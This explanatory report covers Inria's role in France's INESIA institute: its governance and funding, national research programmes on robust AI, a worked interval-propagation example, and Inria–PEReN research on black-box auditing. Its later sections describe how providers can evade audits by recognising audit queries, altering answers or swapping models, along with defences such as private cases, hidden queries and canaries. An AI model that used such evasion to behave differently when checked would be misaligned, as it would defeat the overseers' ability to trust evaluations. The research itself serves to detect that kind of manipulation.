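# Inria's part in INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation and security

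## What INESIA is and what Inria is meant to do in it

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is the French state's institute for AI evaluation and security. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, a week before Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Two government bodies steer it: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), under the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry. Four existing public bodies do the work: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation; and Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology.

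INESIA is closer to a standing arrangement among the four bodies than a legal entity, which makes it hard to tell which work belongs to it. An Inria researcher who studies how to test a language model may be working for INESIA, for a national programme that Inria steers, or on a question of their own choosing, and the resulting paper could look much the same in each case.

### Why France created it

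At the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries including France committed to identifying and evaluating the risks of AI. Britain and the United States moved quickly to evaluate risks to their national security. *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a paper published by the think tank Institut Montaigne before INESIA was created, judged that France had fallen behind and urged the government to open an evaluation centre in 2024.

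INESIA came slightly later and gave France a seat in the international network of AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced models and compare their methods. According to LNE (2025), the network had ten institutes, including those in the United States, Kenya, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

In public, ministers mostly justified the institute by the need for trust. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI and digital affairs, said it would help France "understand intelligence models to build trust", InDiplomacy reported. The prime minister's foreword to the French government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) also presents INESIA as a way to create trust. The motive is partly economic, since firms and citizens who distrust AI will be slow to use it. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence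 artificielle* (2025), a report by the state's auditors, lists INESIA among measures to speed up businesses' use of AI. The motive is also diplomatic. France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence in AI safety, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026).

### What each member brings

LNE brings more than 15 years of specialist experience in AI metrology and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image-processing and robotics systems. Metrology is the science of measurement. For AI, it means specifying the test data, scoring rule and margin of error so that a second laboratory could repeat the test and get a comparable result.

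ANSSI knows how attackers get into computer systems and how organisations should respond. As part of its work on AI, it organised a simulated cyber crisis around the Paris summit. *Exercice de crise cyber du Sommet de l'IA* (2025) presents the lessons, together with a kit in English that other organisations can use to run the exercise. ANSSI published this under its own name, so it illustrates the agency's expertise and should not count as INESIA work without further evidence.

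PEReN analyses platforms and algorithms for regulators. It worked with Inria before INESIA existed, through Regalia, an Inria project that studies the algorithms of large online platforms from the outside.

Inria, a public research body under the ministers for research and industry, contributes research to INESIA. The *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024), by the state research evaluator Hcéres, traces Inria's origins to 1967 and the Plan Calcul, the government's plan for a French computer industry. Inria's scientists work in project teams, many of which are shared with universities.

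The state has also made Inria its digital programmes agency. In this role, Inria steers national research programmes in digital science, brings together the institutions involved and coordinates their work with European programmes, according to its *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025). An Inria poster (2025) lists eight of these national programmes under France 2030, the state's 54-billion-euro investment plan, and two more that span several fields.

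Inria's role as an agency is meant to supply coordination that, according to the state's auditors, French research lacks. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the auditors said that universities and national research bodies each keep their own strategy, often without regard to any national one. The official national research strategy had lapsed five years earlier. Funding consisted mainly of basic support for laboratories and open competitions, neither of which fitted easily with the needs of public policy. As an agency, Inria can contribute the work of its own teams to INESIA and also direct money and attention at other institutions towards questions of evaluation.

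### Evaluation, robustness and trustworthiness

Evaluation means measuring, by a stated method, what an AI system does and how well and safely it does it. The method matters because a claim that a chatbot "answers 90% of questions correctly" is of little use unless the reader knows which questions were asked, in which language, who or what marked the answers, and which version of the chatbot was running.

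Robustness is the property that a system's output stays correct when someone changes its input slightly or maliciously. For systems that sort inputs into classes, there is an exact version. Take a classifier f, an input x that f labels correctly, and a permitted amount of change ε. Then f is robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

If x is a photograph of a stop sign, the definition requires the system to still identify a stop sign after any change to the pixels smaller than ε. The words "for every" make this demanding, because a test can only try some of the altered images. The choice of distance also matters a great deal, because a system may withstand small changes to pixels and still fail when somebody puts a sticker on the sign. For text, it is not obvious what counts as a "small" change.

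Trustworthiness is broader and has no formula. A trustworthy system gives people good grounds to rely on it for a particular use, which usually requires reliability, robustness, security, some transparency and a human who can step in. Trustworthiness differs from trust, which is an attitude people can have even towards a bad system. The ministers' argument that evaluation builds trust therefore depends on evaluations being able to produce bad results, and on someone publishing those results.

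People also use "evaluation" loosely for several kinds of output with very different consequences. The table uses the example of an imaginary chatbot that gives medical advice in French.

| Output | Example | Who can issue it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Rewording a question in slang often makes medical chatbots give worse advice | Any researcher | None in law; other researchers can check it |
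| Test | Version 3 of this chatbot gave unsafe advice in 40 of 1,000 reworded questions | Any body with access to the system and a method | None in law, though a regulator may use it as evidence |
| Certification | The chatbot meets the requirements of a published standard | A certification body | Buyers may ask for it, and some laws require it |
| Regulatory decision | The company must correct the chatbot or withdraw it | An authority with powers under the law | Binding, and open to challenge in court |

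Inria normally produces research results, and LNE normally runs tests. LNE and ANSSI also issue certificates, in their own names and under their own schemes. The authorities that enforce the law make regulatory decisions, and INESIA's role is to support them in this.

### Inria's stated role

Inria described its role in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview it published around the time of the summit. The interviewees were Fabien Le Voyer, who directs the AI programme of the digital programmes agency, and Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI.

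According to Le Voyer, INESIA grew out of existing cooperation. Inria had held bilateral agreements with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for several years and had worked with them on evaluation for more than a year before the launch. He did not give the terms of these agreements, and the only related joint project he named was Regalia's work with PEReN. By his account, INESIA adds a common strategy, where Inria had previously dealt with each partner separately.

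Le Voyer also said that INESIA works within the European Union's AI Act and covers all the systems the Act regulates, while safety institutes abroad concentrate on the security of the most advanced models. He promised metrics, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

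This remit is ambitious, and some parts are harder to test than others. Existing techniques can score accuracy, at least for a narrow task, but there is no agreed measure of whether a human supervisor can really overrule a system. Much of what Le Voyer promised therefore needs research before testing can begin, which is the main reason for having Inria in the institute. Le Voyer says progress on such topics is impossible "without access to the forefront of science and technology".

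Le Voyer listed these missions for INESIA:

- to consolidate a research programme on evaluation, led by Inria as programmes agency, and to involve the whole national scientific community in it;
- to support the regulator in applying the AI Act;
- to measure how well and how dependably AI systems work, and how they compare, with new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where none exist, for example in French.

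LNE gave a slightly different list in the same weeks: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Both lists include evaluation and support for the regulator. But Le Voyer's list omits securing advanced models, and LNE mentions structuring French research as a benefit of INESIA, not a mission. Perhaps each body stressed what it does itself. ANSSI would be the obvious lead for securing advanced models, though neither list names it for the job. The research programme is the only mission with a named leader, Inria.

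Both lists date from early 2025 and state purposes but no tasks or deadlines. Inria went further in September 2026 by launching its 13.5-million-euro Evaluation of AI programme. The full title of LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, calls the programme a "scientific roadmap" for AI evaluation and security. The notice links the programme to Inria's agency role and to France 2030 but does not mention INESIA. So the programme is a roadmap for research, whereas one for INESIA as a whole would also have to give tasks to ANSSI, LNE and PEReN.

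Le Voyer did directly credit Inria's participation in INESIA for a contribution to a report on the cybersecurity risks of AI and a planned public ranking of language models in French, so in these cases at least, Inria itself distinguishes INESIA's work from its own.

Alahari made a more general case for Inria's involvement. He argued that research teams around the world study evaluation without an organised movement, while new models come out every month, and that if researchers cannot assess those models, they cannot tell companies or the public whether or how to use them. He called Inria "a neutral actor" meant to work with everybody. Inria is a public body with no commercial chatbot to defend, which partly supports his claim. But it also coordinates the research side of France's national AI strategy and has created a company, Probabl, to develop the machine-learning library scikit-learn.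 It therefore has an interest in the success of French AI, and its neutrality would be easier to accept in a test of American models than in one that compared them with French competitors.

### The dispute over legal personality

Le Voyer said that INESIA "does not have legal personality" and that setting it up did not create a new entity. It therefore cannot sign contracts, employ people, own equipment, hold a budget or appear in court in its own name. Every engineer who works on its tests is employed by another organisation, and a member or a ministry must sign any agreement with an AI company for access to a model.

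Relying on existing bodies was practical because their specialists could start at once. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes the mission as bringing together the main national specialists "already in existence". A new agency would have needed a founding text, a director, premises and a recruitment campaign, and it would probably have hired from the same four bodies. Le Voyer defended the arrangement on similar grounds, saying it gave people who already worked together a shared strategy without creating a new structure.

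It is unclear how much time this saved. In November 2025, nearly ten months after the launch, the Cour des comptes still recommended that the state speed up the creation of INESIA. This may partly reflect an early stage, because the auditors did most of their fieldwork between March and May 2025, when the institute was only a few months old. But they kept the recommendation in the final text after hearings in September.

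The same report also found that the governance of French AI policy had "remained complex", despite some improvements, and that spending was slow. By 30 June 2025, the state had used only 35% of the 1.1 billion euros planned for 2023 to 2025. These findings concern the national strategy and not INESIA in particular, but an institute with two steering bodies, four members and no account of its own adds to the complexity that the auditors criticised.

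Institut Montaigne is the closest thing to a named opponent of INESIA's present form, although it wrote before INESIA existed. It agreed with the government that the first step was to pool existing bodies, and proposed doing so in an evaluation centre. But it wanted that centre to prepare the way for an authority created by law, which would push AI policy forward and give companies a single place to get help complying with the European rules. INESIA matches the proposed centre, but there is no sign in Le Voyer's account or LNE's that the government planned the authority.

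The practical objections to INESIA are that its funding, staffing and legal responsibility are unclear. LNE names France 2030 as a source of support but gives no amount, and neither LNE nor Le Voyer gives a headcount. If a test published under INESIA's name wrongly described a company's model as unsafe, the company could not sue INESIA and would have to sue the state or whichever member ran the test. The two steering bodies could also want different things from the same result, since the SGDSN handles national security and the DGE promotes the growth of French firms.

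This could be fixed without creating a new agency. PEPR IA, the national AI research programme, is not a separate institution either, and CEA, CNRS and Inria lead it jointly. CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle, un grand programme de recherche* (2024) gave the programme's budget of 73 million euros over six years on the first day. INESIA's members could also publish a budget and name the body responsible for each test without any change in the law.

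## National research programmes on robust AI and on evaluation

The French state was funding research on reliable AI several years before it created INESIA. In July 2018 a government innovation council chose two "grand challenges" on AI, one of which was how to secure, certify and improve the reliability of systems that use AI. Part of the money went to Confiance.ai, a platform that has put online more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI. The Cour des comptes found that the challenges lost momentum once their coordinators left, and that monitoring of the funding and results became patchy.

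Another scheme of the period, Challenges IA, supported ten companies and seven public administrations that wanted to apply AI. The DGE judged that it performed poorly. The sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten, with no rigorous evaluation of how robust it was for the intended use.

The national programme PEPR IA funds research on making AI systems robust, among other topics. A second national programme, Evaluation of AI, funds research on measuring whether AI systems are safe and reliable.

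### PEPR IA

The government announced PEPR IA in November 2021, but the programme took more than two years to start. LRI's *PEPR IA*, a page from a French computer science laboratory, dates the mission letter to 14 December 2022. The letter gave CEA (the atomic energy commission), CNRS (the national centre for scientific research) and Inria two months to design the programme. The state committed the first money in October 2023, and the public launch followed on 25 March 2024. The budget is 73 million euros over six years, or about 12 million a year.

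CNRS, CEA and Inria each supply a director for PEPR IA. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* lists Massih-Reza Amini for CNRS and François Terrier for CEA. The director from Inria is Karteek Alahari, who also made the public case for Inria's role in INESIA. PEPR IA began ten months before INESIA existed, so it is not INESIA work.

PEPR IA groups its first nine projects under these themes:

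- frugal and embedded AI, meaning systems that need little energy or data, or that run inside devices such as vehicles;
- trustworthy and distributed AI, where "distributed" means that the computing takes place on several machines;
- the mathematical foundations of AI.

The themes reflect the priorities of late 2021. According to the Cour des comptes, the designers included trust to contain the risk of runaway systems, and frugal and embedded AI because CEA and French industry were already strong in those areas. They consulted scientists widely, but generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, did not emerge as a priority.

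PEPR IA has since tried to catch up through a call for projects on the mathematics of deep learning. ANR, the national research funding agency, lists Géné-Pi and MAGICALL among the projects proposed for funding in December 2025 (*Appel à projets*, 2025). Géné-Pi, led by Claire Boyer at Université Paris-Saclay, is on generative AI and mathematics. MAGICALL, led by Giulio Biroli, studies how a generative model's error varies with its internal settings. The two projects could help explain why such models work, but they are not methods for testing a finished chatbot.

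According to the auditors, PEPR IA had involved 150 researchers in more than 50 teams by 2025 and had recruited 150 doctoral students. Conferences had accepted nearly 90 of its papers, two thirds of them at leading venues. This is a respectable output for a programme about a year old, but these figures measure only activity. The auditors did not break the papers down by project or report whether any had made a system measurably more robust.

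### FOUNDRY and SAIF

The two projects closest to INESIA's concerns are FOUNDRY, on robustness, and SAIF, on formal methods, which are techniques for proving that software behaves as intended.

According to PEPR IA's project slides, FOUNDRY aims to develop a new theory of robustness that covers attacks, corrupted data and changes in the environment, while preserving fairness and privacy. The slides illustrate the problem with a well-known example in which a tiny change to a photograph of a pig makes a classifier label it an airliner.

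The earlier definition of robustness, which covers changes to an input smaller than ε, fits the pig example but not the rest of FOUNDRY's programme. If somebody corrupts the training data, the classifier itself changes, and it may be stable around each input but still wrong. The environment can also change. A car's vision system trained in dry weather may encounter snow, which alters the image of the road by more than any small ε.

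The condition about fairness and privacy makes the task harder. One defence against corrupted data is to give less weight to unusual examples, but data from people in small minorities may also look unusual, and a system that gives it less weight will serve them badly. A theory that covers only robustness could lead researchers to choose such a system.

SAIF belongs to a line of research that looks for mathematical proof as well as good test results.

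### How interval propagation proves a property

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set. Interval propagation is one of the simplest ways to do this for a neural network. It replaces each input number with a range, then calculates, step by step, a range that must contain every value the network could produce.

Take a very small network with inputs x1 and x2:

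h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y = h1 + h2 − 1

The expression max(0, …), a standard component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. In this example, the decision is safe if y is above 0. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, so y = 1 and the decision is safe.

Now let each input vary by 0.1 in either direction.

1. x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.
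2. x1 − x2 is smallest at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and largest at 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The sum x1 + x2 has the same range.
3. Both ranges are positive, so h1 and h2 also lie between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. y therefore lies between 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and 1.2 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.4.

The whole range is above 0, so the calculation has proved safety for infinitely many inputs, including inputs no tester would have thought to try.

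With a variation of 0.4, the same steps put h1 and h2 between 0.2 and 1.8, and y between −0.6 and 2.6. Part of that range is below 0, so the method cannot prove the network safe. The network is safe nonetheless, because both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 remain positive. Therefore y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) − 1 = 2·x1 − 1, which stays between 0.2 and 1.8.

The error comes from treating h1 and h2 as if they varied independently. For a given x1, h1 is lowest when x2 is 0.4, and h2 is lowest when x2 is −0.4. The figure of −0.6 is the sum of these two lowest values, but x2 cannot be 0.4 and −0.4 at once.

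For any variation ε up to 0.5, the interval method gives a lower bound of 1 − 4ε for y, while the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. The method can therefore prove safety only for ε below 0.25, although the network is safe for every ε below 0.5. Anyone judging a product by such results can rely on a correct proof of safety but cannot conclude from a failed proof that the system is unsafe.

One way to narrow the gap is to keep the formulas for h1 and h2 instead of only their ranges, so that x2 cancels out as it did above. Another is to cut the range of x2 into slices and check each separately. With a variation of 0.4, a slice of width w gives a minimum of 0.2 − w for y, so five slices of width 0.16 are enough to prove safety.

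However, slicing quickly produces too many cases to check. In this example only x2 needs slicing, but in a large network it is hard to tell which inputs do. Slicing each of 100 inputs into five would produce 5^100 cases, a 70-digit number, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. Much of the research in this field aims to get tighter ranges with fewer cases.

### Why large language models are harder

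Size is an obstacle for large language models, which have billions of internal numbers, while the example has a handful. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write down what to prove, specifying a precise set of inputs and a precise condition on the output. In the example, these were "x1 and x2 within 0.4 of their starting values" and "y above 0".

A proof about a chatbot that gives medical advice would naturally cover every reasonable rewording of a patient's question, but no formula describes that set. A language model converts words into lists of numbers, so a researcher could instead write a proof that covers a range of those numbers. Even a correct proof of this kind could be of little use in predicting how the chatbot would answer patients, because most points in the range would correspond to no actual text, and a genuine rewording in slang might fall outside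 it.

The output condition is no easier to specify, because whether advice is dangerous depends on the patient, and doctors may disagree about it. A researcher could train a second model to classify answers as dangerous or not, then prove that it never labels an answer dangerous, but those labels could be wrong.

This leaves testing as the main way to evaluate such systems, though it supports weaker conclusions. If 1,000 randomly chosen questions produce no dangerous answer, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to questions drawn from the same source. It does not cover an attacker who searches for a wording that produces a dangerous answer, which is the situation ANSSI and the SGDSN have most reason to worry about.

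Formal methods may be more useful for checking what a language model produces. Inria's *Améliorer mutuellement IA et méthodes formelles pour concevoir des systèmes fiables* (2026) describes FRAIME, a project that Inria's Rennes centre and Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre began in September 2025. Its premise is that language models calculate with probabilities and rarely offer formal guarantees, which keeps them out of many critical industrial systems. FRAIME aims to attach mathematical proofs to the results AI produces and to use AI to make proof software faster and more flexible.

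This division of labour is promising when the output is a computer program, because engineers can often state exactly what a program should do. It helps much less with medical advice. FRAIME is a "Défi Inria", a project in which several Inria teams work on one large problem. Inria does not present it as part of PEPR IA or INESIA, but it bears on a question that INESIA needs answered.

### The Evaluation of AI programme

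Inria announced the Evaluation of AI programme on 22 September 2026, acting as the state's digital programmes agency. According to LaLIST's summary, the programme aims to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The summary does not specify research themes, partners or a timetable, so it is unclear whether the programme will work on formal proofs, chatbot tests, attacks or something else.

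The programme's budget is 13.5 million euros, which is less than a fifth of PEPR IA's total and slightly more than PEPR IA receives in an average year. If the new programme also ran for six years, it would have about 2.25 million euros a year. That could support a modest number of doctoral students and engineers, but it would not cover much if the researchers also had to pay for the large amounts of computing that repeated tests of advanced models require.

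The difference in purpose matters as much as the difference in size. PEPR IA is meant to produce breakthroughs that strengthen France's position in AI, with robustness as one of several desirable qualities. A method from FOUNDRY might help a French company build a better model. Evaluation research has to work on models built by others, often abroad, who may not share the details. Interval propagation, for instance, requires the network's internal numbers. Without them, an evaluator has to use black-box audits, which rely only on inputs and outputs.

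The programme is probably connected with INESIA, because its full title repeats most of the institute's name and it fits the research mission that Fabien Le Voyer described for Inria within INESIA.

The Cour des comptes lists 36 million euros of France 2030 funding for the evaluation and security of models, an item it describes as the creation of INESIA. The early announcements by LNE and Inria did not give this amount. The auditors also noted that INESIA relies on a strong research component, which it funds indirectly. The 13.5 million euros could therefore be the research share of the 36 million, but neither the auditors nor LaLIST make that connection. Because the programme's formal place in the institute is unsettled, it is best described as Inria-led research on INESIA's subject.

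### Can anyone follow the money?

By 30 June 2025, five months after INESIA's launch, the state had not committed (formally promised to a recipient) any of those 36 million euros. It had also not chosen the body that would pay them out. The auditors' figures for that date, in millions of euros, allow a comparison with other parts of the national AI strategy's second phase.

| Item | Planned | Committed | Paid |
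|---|---:|---:|---:|
| INESIA | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PEPR IA | 73.0 | 61.5 | 25.0 |
| AI Clusters (nine university centres) | 360.0 | 360.0 | 61.2 |
| Whole second phase | 1,055.2 | 830 | 289 |

The auditors' summary gives a spending rate of 35%, which is payments as a share of commitments. Payments are only about 27% of the whole planned budget. PEPR IA did somewhat better, at 34%, although it was only 15 months into a six-year programme.

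The Cour des comptes blamed the delays partly on France 2030's complicated procedures. Any investment above 15 million euros needs approval from the plan's executive committee and then from the prime minister, which takes several months. The Evaluation of AI programme, at 13.5 million euros, falls below that threshold, so it may have avoided these approvals.

The auditors were more critical of how the state had tracked the strategy's first phase, from 2018 to 2022, than of the slow spending. The responsible administrations had not kept a rigorous record of what they planned, committed and spent, and had great difficulty reconstructing reliable figures for the audit. The auditors put commitments at about 1.3 billion euros, out of 1.5 billion planned, and labelled the committed amounts as approximations. They could not establish a reliable figure for private funding.

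One cause was that the first phase drew on many general budgets, so officials had to decide afterwards which spending counted as AI. The second phase is easier to track because all its funding comes from France 2030. The investment secretariat that manages the plan improved its monitoring in 2024 and sends parliament quarterly financial reports. But the auditors found that the different bodies' figures still did not fully match, and that no document covered all public spending on AI. The total also depends heavily on what counts as AI spending. Under a broader definition, France 2030 had committed 3.4 billion euros to AI by the end of 2024, about four times the amount committed under the strategy itself by mid-2025.

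The indicators of success are another problem for INESIA. In 2024 the government chose four for the whole strategy. INESIA's budget falls under embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI, for which the indicator is the total money that French AI start-ups raise from investors. That total has no clear connection with the quality of an evaluation, and it could even fall if a test exposed a French model's faults. A better indicator might be the number of test methods that other laboratories have reproduced, or the number of faults that developers corrected after a test.

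The auditors finalise their findings only after considering replies from the ministries and bodies concerned, and the court annexes those replies to its published reports. The auditors therefore kept their criticisms of budget tracking after the government had a chance to contest them. They also recommended that a dedicated secretariat coordinate AI policy across ministries by the end of 2025. Until then, a national coordinator had done this with little more than one deputy.

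The opposition deputy Antoine Valentin was still seeking a fuller answer on 14 July 2026, when he asked the minister for AI to report on the strategy's first two phases objective by objective. The Assemblée's record of his written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, shows no reply. Valentin also said that the strategy had no national coordinator from July 2025 to March 2026. He cited the auditors' report for this, but it came out in November 2025 and so cannot be the source for the later months. If his dates are correct, the post was empty when the auditors' deadline for stronger coordination passed.

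The next round of funding may be no easier to trace. In June 2026 the prime minister promised a further 655 million euros for AI, which Valentin describes as France 2030 money. Boero (2026) reported in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* that the 2027 budget bill, presented on 1 October, had no article on AI and did not clearly show the promised sum.

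## Auditing algorithms from outside: Inria's work with PEReN

Regulators who suspect an online platform of treating people unfairly usually cannot see its code, its training data or the internal numbers of its models. They can still send it requests, as a customer would, and record the answers. Inria launched the Regalia project in 2020 to develop tools for this kind of check, known as a black-box audit.

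### Regalia and PEReN

Benoît Rottembourg has led the Regalia project at Inria. According to Inria, the project builds software and datasets that show how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers, and public bodies including the Cour des comptes have asked for its expertise. In July 2022 the European Parliament approved the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate large platforms. Rottembourg expected these laws to lead to new ways of auditing, including black-box audits.

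One of Regalia's subjects is Amazon's Buy Box, the part of a product page that features one seller's offer when several sell the same item. Competition authorities in several countries have investigated or punished Amazon for favouring itself on its marketplace. Mouton and Rottembourg (2024), in *Auditing the Ranking Strategy of a Marketplace's Algorithm*, studied the Buy Box with surrogate models, simpler models that imitate the choices an outsider can observe. An investigator can examine a surrogate to see, for example, how much weight it gives to price, but Amazon's real rule could differ.

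Regalia has also studied debt collection. *Audit de biais algorithmiques* (Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial, 2025) reports that customers fail to pay for more than 2% of subscriptions, such as phone and water contracts, each month. A phone operator can have several million unpaid accounts, worth over 100 million euros a year. Companies use fixed rules and scoring algorithms to decide how to pursue each debt, so they inevitably treat customers differently. An auditor must determine whether those differences disadvantage a protected group.

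Regalia's current status is unclear. RNSR's *REGALIA Régulation de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), an entry in the national register of research units, lists the unit as created in 2025, located in the Bordeaux area and closed. This could mean the project has ended or only that its administrative form has changed.

In 2021, its first full year, PEReN took on 25 projects, including a tool for collecting data from websites and an audit of smartphone applications, according to the news site ActuIA. ActuIA also reported that platforms cannot oppose PEReN's powers over data. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* leaves out some projects, or describes them only vaguely, because they are confidential. Published papers may therefore give an incomplete picture of its work with Inria.

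Inria and PEReN were planning joint research by 2022, when *Auditing the mutations of online AI-models* (Verney, Le Merrer and Trédan) proposed a doctoral project. Lucas Verney worked at PEReN, Erwan Le Merrer at Inria and Gilles Trédan at LAAS, a CNRS laboratory in Toulouse. Le Merrer and Trédan later wrote several papers on auditing with Augustin Godinot, who listed both Inria and PEReN as affiliations.

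### A black-box audit, step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's algorithm treats two groups of applicants, A and B, alike.

1. The auditor chooses a property to measure. A common choice is the demographic parity gap, which is the share of group A that the lender accepts minus the share of group B.
2. The auditor draws queries, here 1,000 applicant profiles from each group, at random from a population that resembles the lender's real applicants.
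3. The auditor submits the profiles and records each acceptance or refusal.
4. The auditor estimates the gap. If the true acceptance rates are 60% and 40%, the lender will accept about 600 profiles from A and 400 from B, which gives a gap of about 0.20.
5. The auditor calculates the margin of error. At 95% confidence it is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000 + 0.4 × 0.6/1,000), or about 0.04.

The estimated gap is 0.20, give or take 0.04. Four times as many queries would halve the margin of error. The gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in their ability to repay, but the regulator can use it to decide where to investigate.

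Step 2 is difficult because an auditor who does not know the distribution of a platform's data gets a biased estimate, as *P2NIA* (2025) shows. For example, if the lender's real applicants are mostly young, an auditor who draws profiles from the whole population will measure the wrong gap.

### When the company recognises the auditor

The margin of error is also valid only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. If the lender recognises the 2,000 profiles and accepts half of each group, the estimated gap falls to about zero, still with a margin of 0.04, while real applicants face a gap of 0.20. With 100,000 profiles per group, the margin would shrink to 0.004, but the estimate would still be about zero.

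The lender has to change only 200 of its 2,000 answers, by refusing 100 people in A whom it would have accepted and accepting 100 in B whom it would have refused. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a general formula. The number of changed answers must be at least

(d − ε) × n,

where d is the true gap among the audited profiles, ε is the largest gap the regulator tolerates and n is the size of the smaller group in the audit. If the gap exceeds the limit by 0.01 and the audit has 400 queries, split evenly, two changed answers are enough.

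A company can often easily tell when it is being audited, because regulators usually announce it. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report, which found that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to search its public advertisement library for scam adverts. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts they returned, which made the library look cleaner without the expense of checking every advertiser.

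### Why flexible models are harder to audit

A company can also answer an audit truthfully and replace the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang introduced a framework for this problem in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and other researchers from Inria, PEReN and LAAS used it to find out which models are hardest to audit.

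They assume that the company tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model of that type, but the new model must give the same answers to the old queries because the auditor could repeat them. The auditor's uncertainty is the most that the gap can differ between two models that fit the recorded answers.

Their main theorem covers model types flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. For these, the uncertainty equals

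2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

Suppose the lender has 10,000 possible applicants in each group and the auditor queries 1,000 from each, again finding a gap of 0.20. The uncertainty is 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. At one extreme, the new model accepts the remaining 9,000 people in A and refuses the remaining 9,000 in B, for a gap of 0.92. At the other, it does the reverse, for a gap of −0.88. The formula depends on how many people the auditor queries in each group but not on which ones, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling.

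No lender would behave this way, and few models can produce every possible pattern. The authors therefore proved a similar result for models that can memorise the answers for a limited number of people and follow a different pattern, with few errors, for everyone else.

They also tested about 500 configurations of four common model types on data about exam results, reoffending and income, with audits covering 10% of each dataset. Uncertainty rose with a model's ability to fit random answers, and came close to its maximum of 2 on the exam and income data. In most cases, choosing the hardest configuration to audit reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

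However, on the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were easy to audit. A lender that cares only about accuracy will probably end up with one of these, so the danger comes mainly from companies that set out to deceive. The experiments covered only yes-or-no decisions, two groups and data in tables, and included no language models. Still, the theorem is a good reason to doubt that better-chosen queries can solve the problem, and Godinot and colleagues concluded that regulators need more than black-box access.

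### Checking answers against private knowledge

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) assumes a harder case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the queries at once, recognises them and can answer however it likes. To detect manipulation, the auditor uses a private set of cases with known correct answers. An unaltered model will get some of them wrong, but a company that alters answers to look fair will usually get more wrong. The auditor therefore checks both that the fairness gap is small and that the number of errors stays below a threshold.

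The paper proves that this fails if the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, because it can then choose answers that are both plausible and fair. Auditors therefore cannot rely on public datasets. Private cases don't help either if their correct answers show no gap between the groups, because the company can then equalise its answers without moving further from the correct ones.

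The experiments used American census data to predict who has a job, and celebrity photographs to predict features such as a smile. To simulate cheating, the researchers applied standard methods for making unfair models fairer, but only to the answers the auditor would see. The simulated company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

The researchers then increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 and measured how large a gap the company could hide without exceeding the error threshold. The hidden gap fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, the prediction of smiles. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. Even honest models make more errors on the harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more of them, which left the company room to cheat.

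This is a serious limitation for lending and hiring, where good models often make mistakes and nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. An auditor who sets the threshold too strictly would also accuse honest companies. A single audit cannot detect changes that the company makes later.

This paper has authors from both Inria and PEReN and came out after INESIA's launch, but its acknowledgements credit ANR and the Swiss National Science Foundation. It is best described as research on a question that INESIA needs answered, as are the joint papers from 2024, which predate the institute.

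### Hidden queries and independent sources

In a 2026 paper written at Inria, two institutions in Montreal and the French engineering school EURECOM, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of questions. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of profiles, and the company commits to an answer for each. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a secret random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from learning which answers the auditor has read.

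A company that wants to cheat must now alter answers across the whole set. To catch it, the auditor includes "canaries", profiles whose true answers the auditor already knows from another source. The paper includes a calculation for a company that tries to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries.

| Decision and groups compared | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, hidden |
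|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
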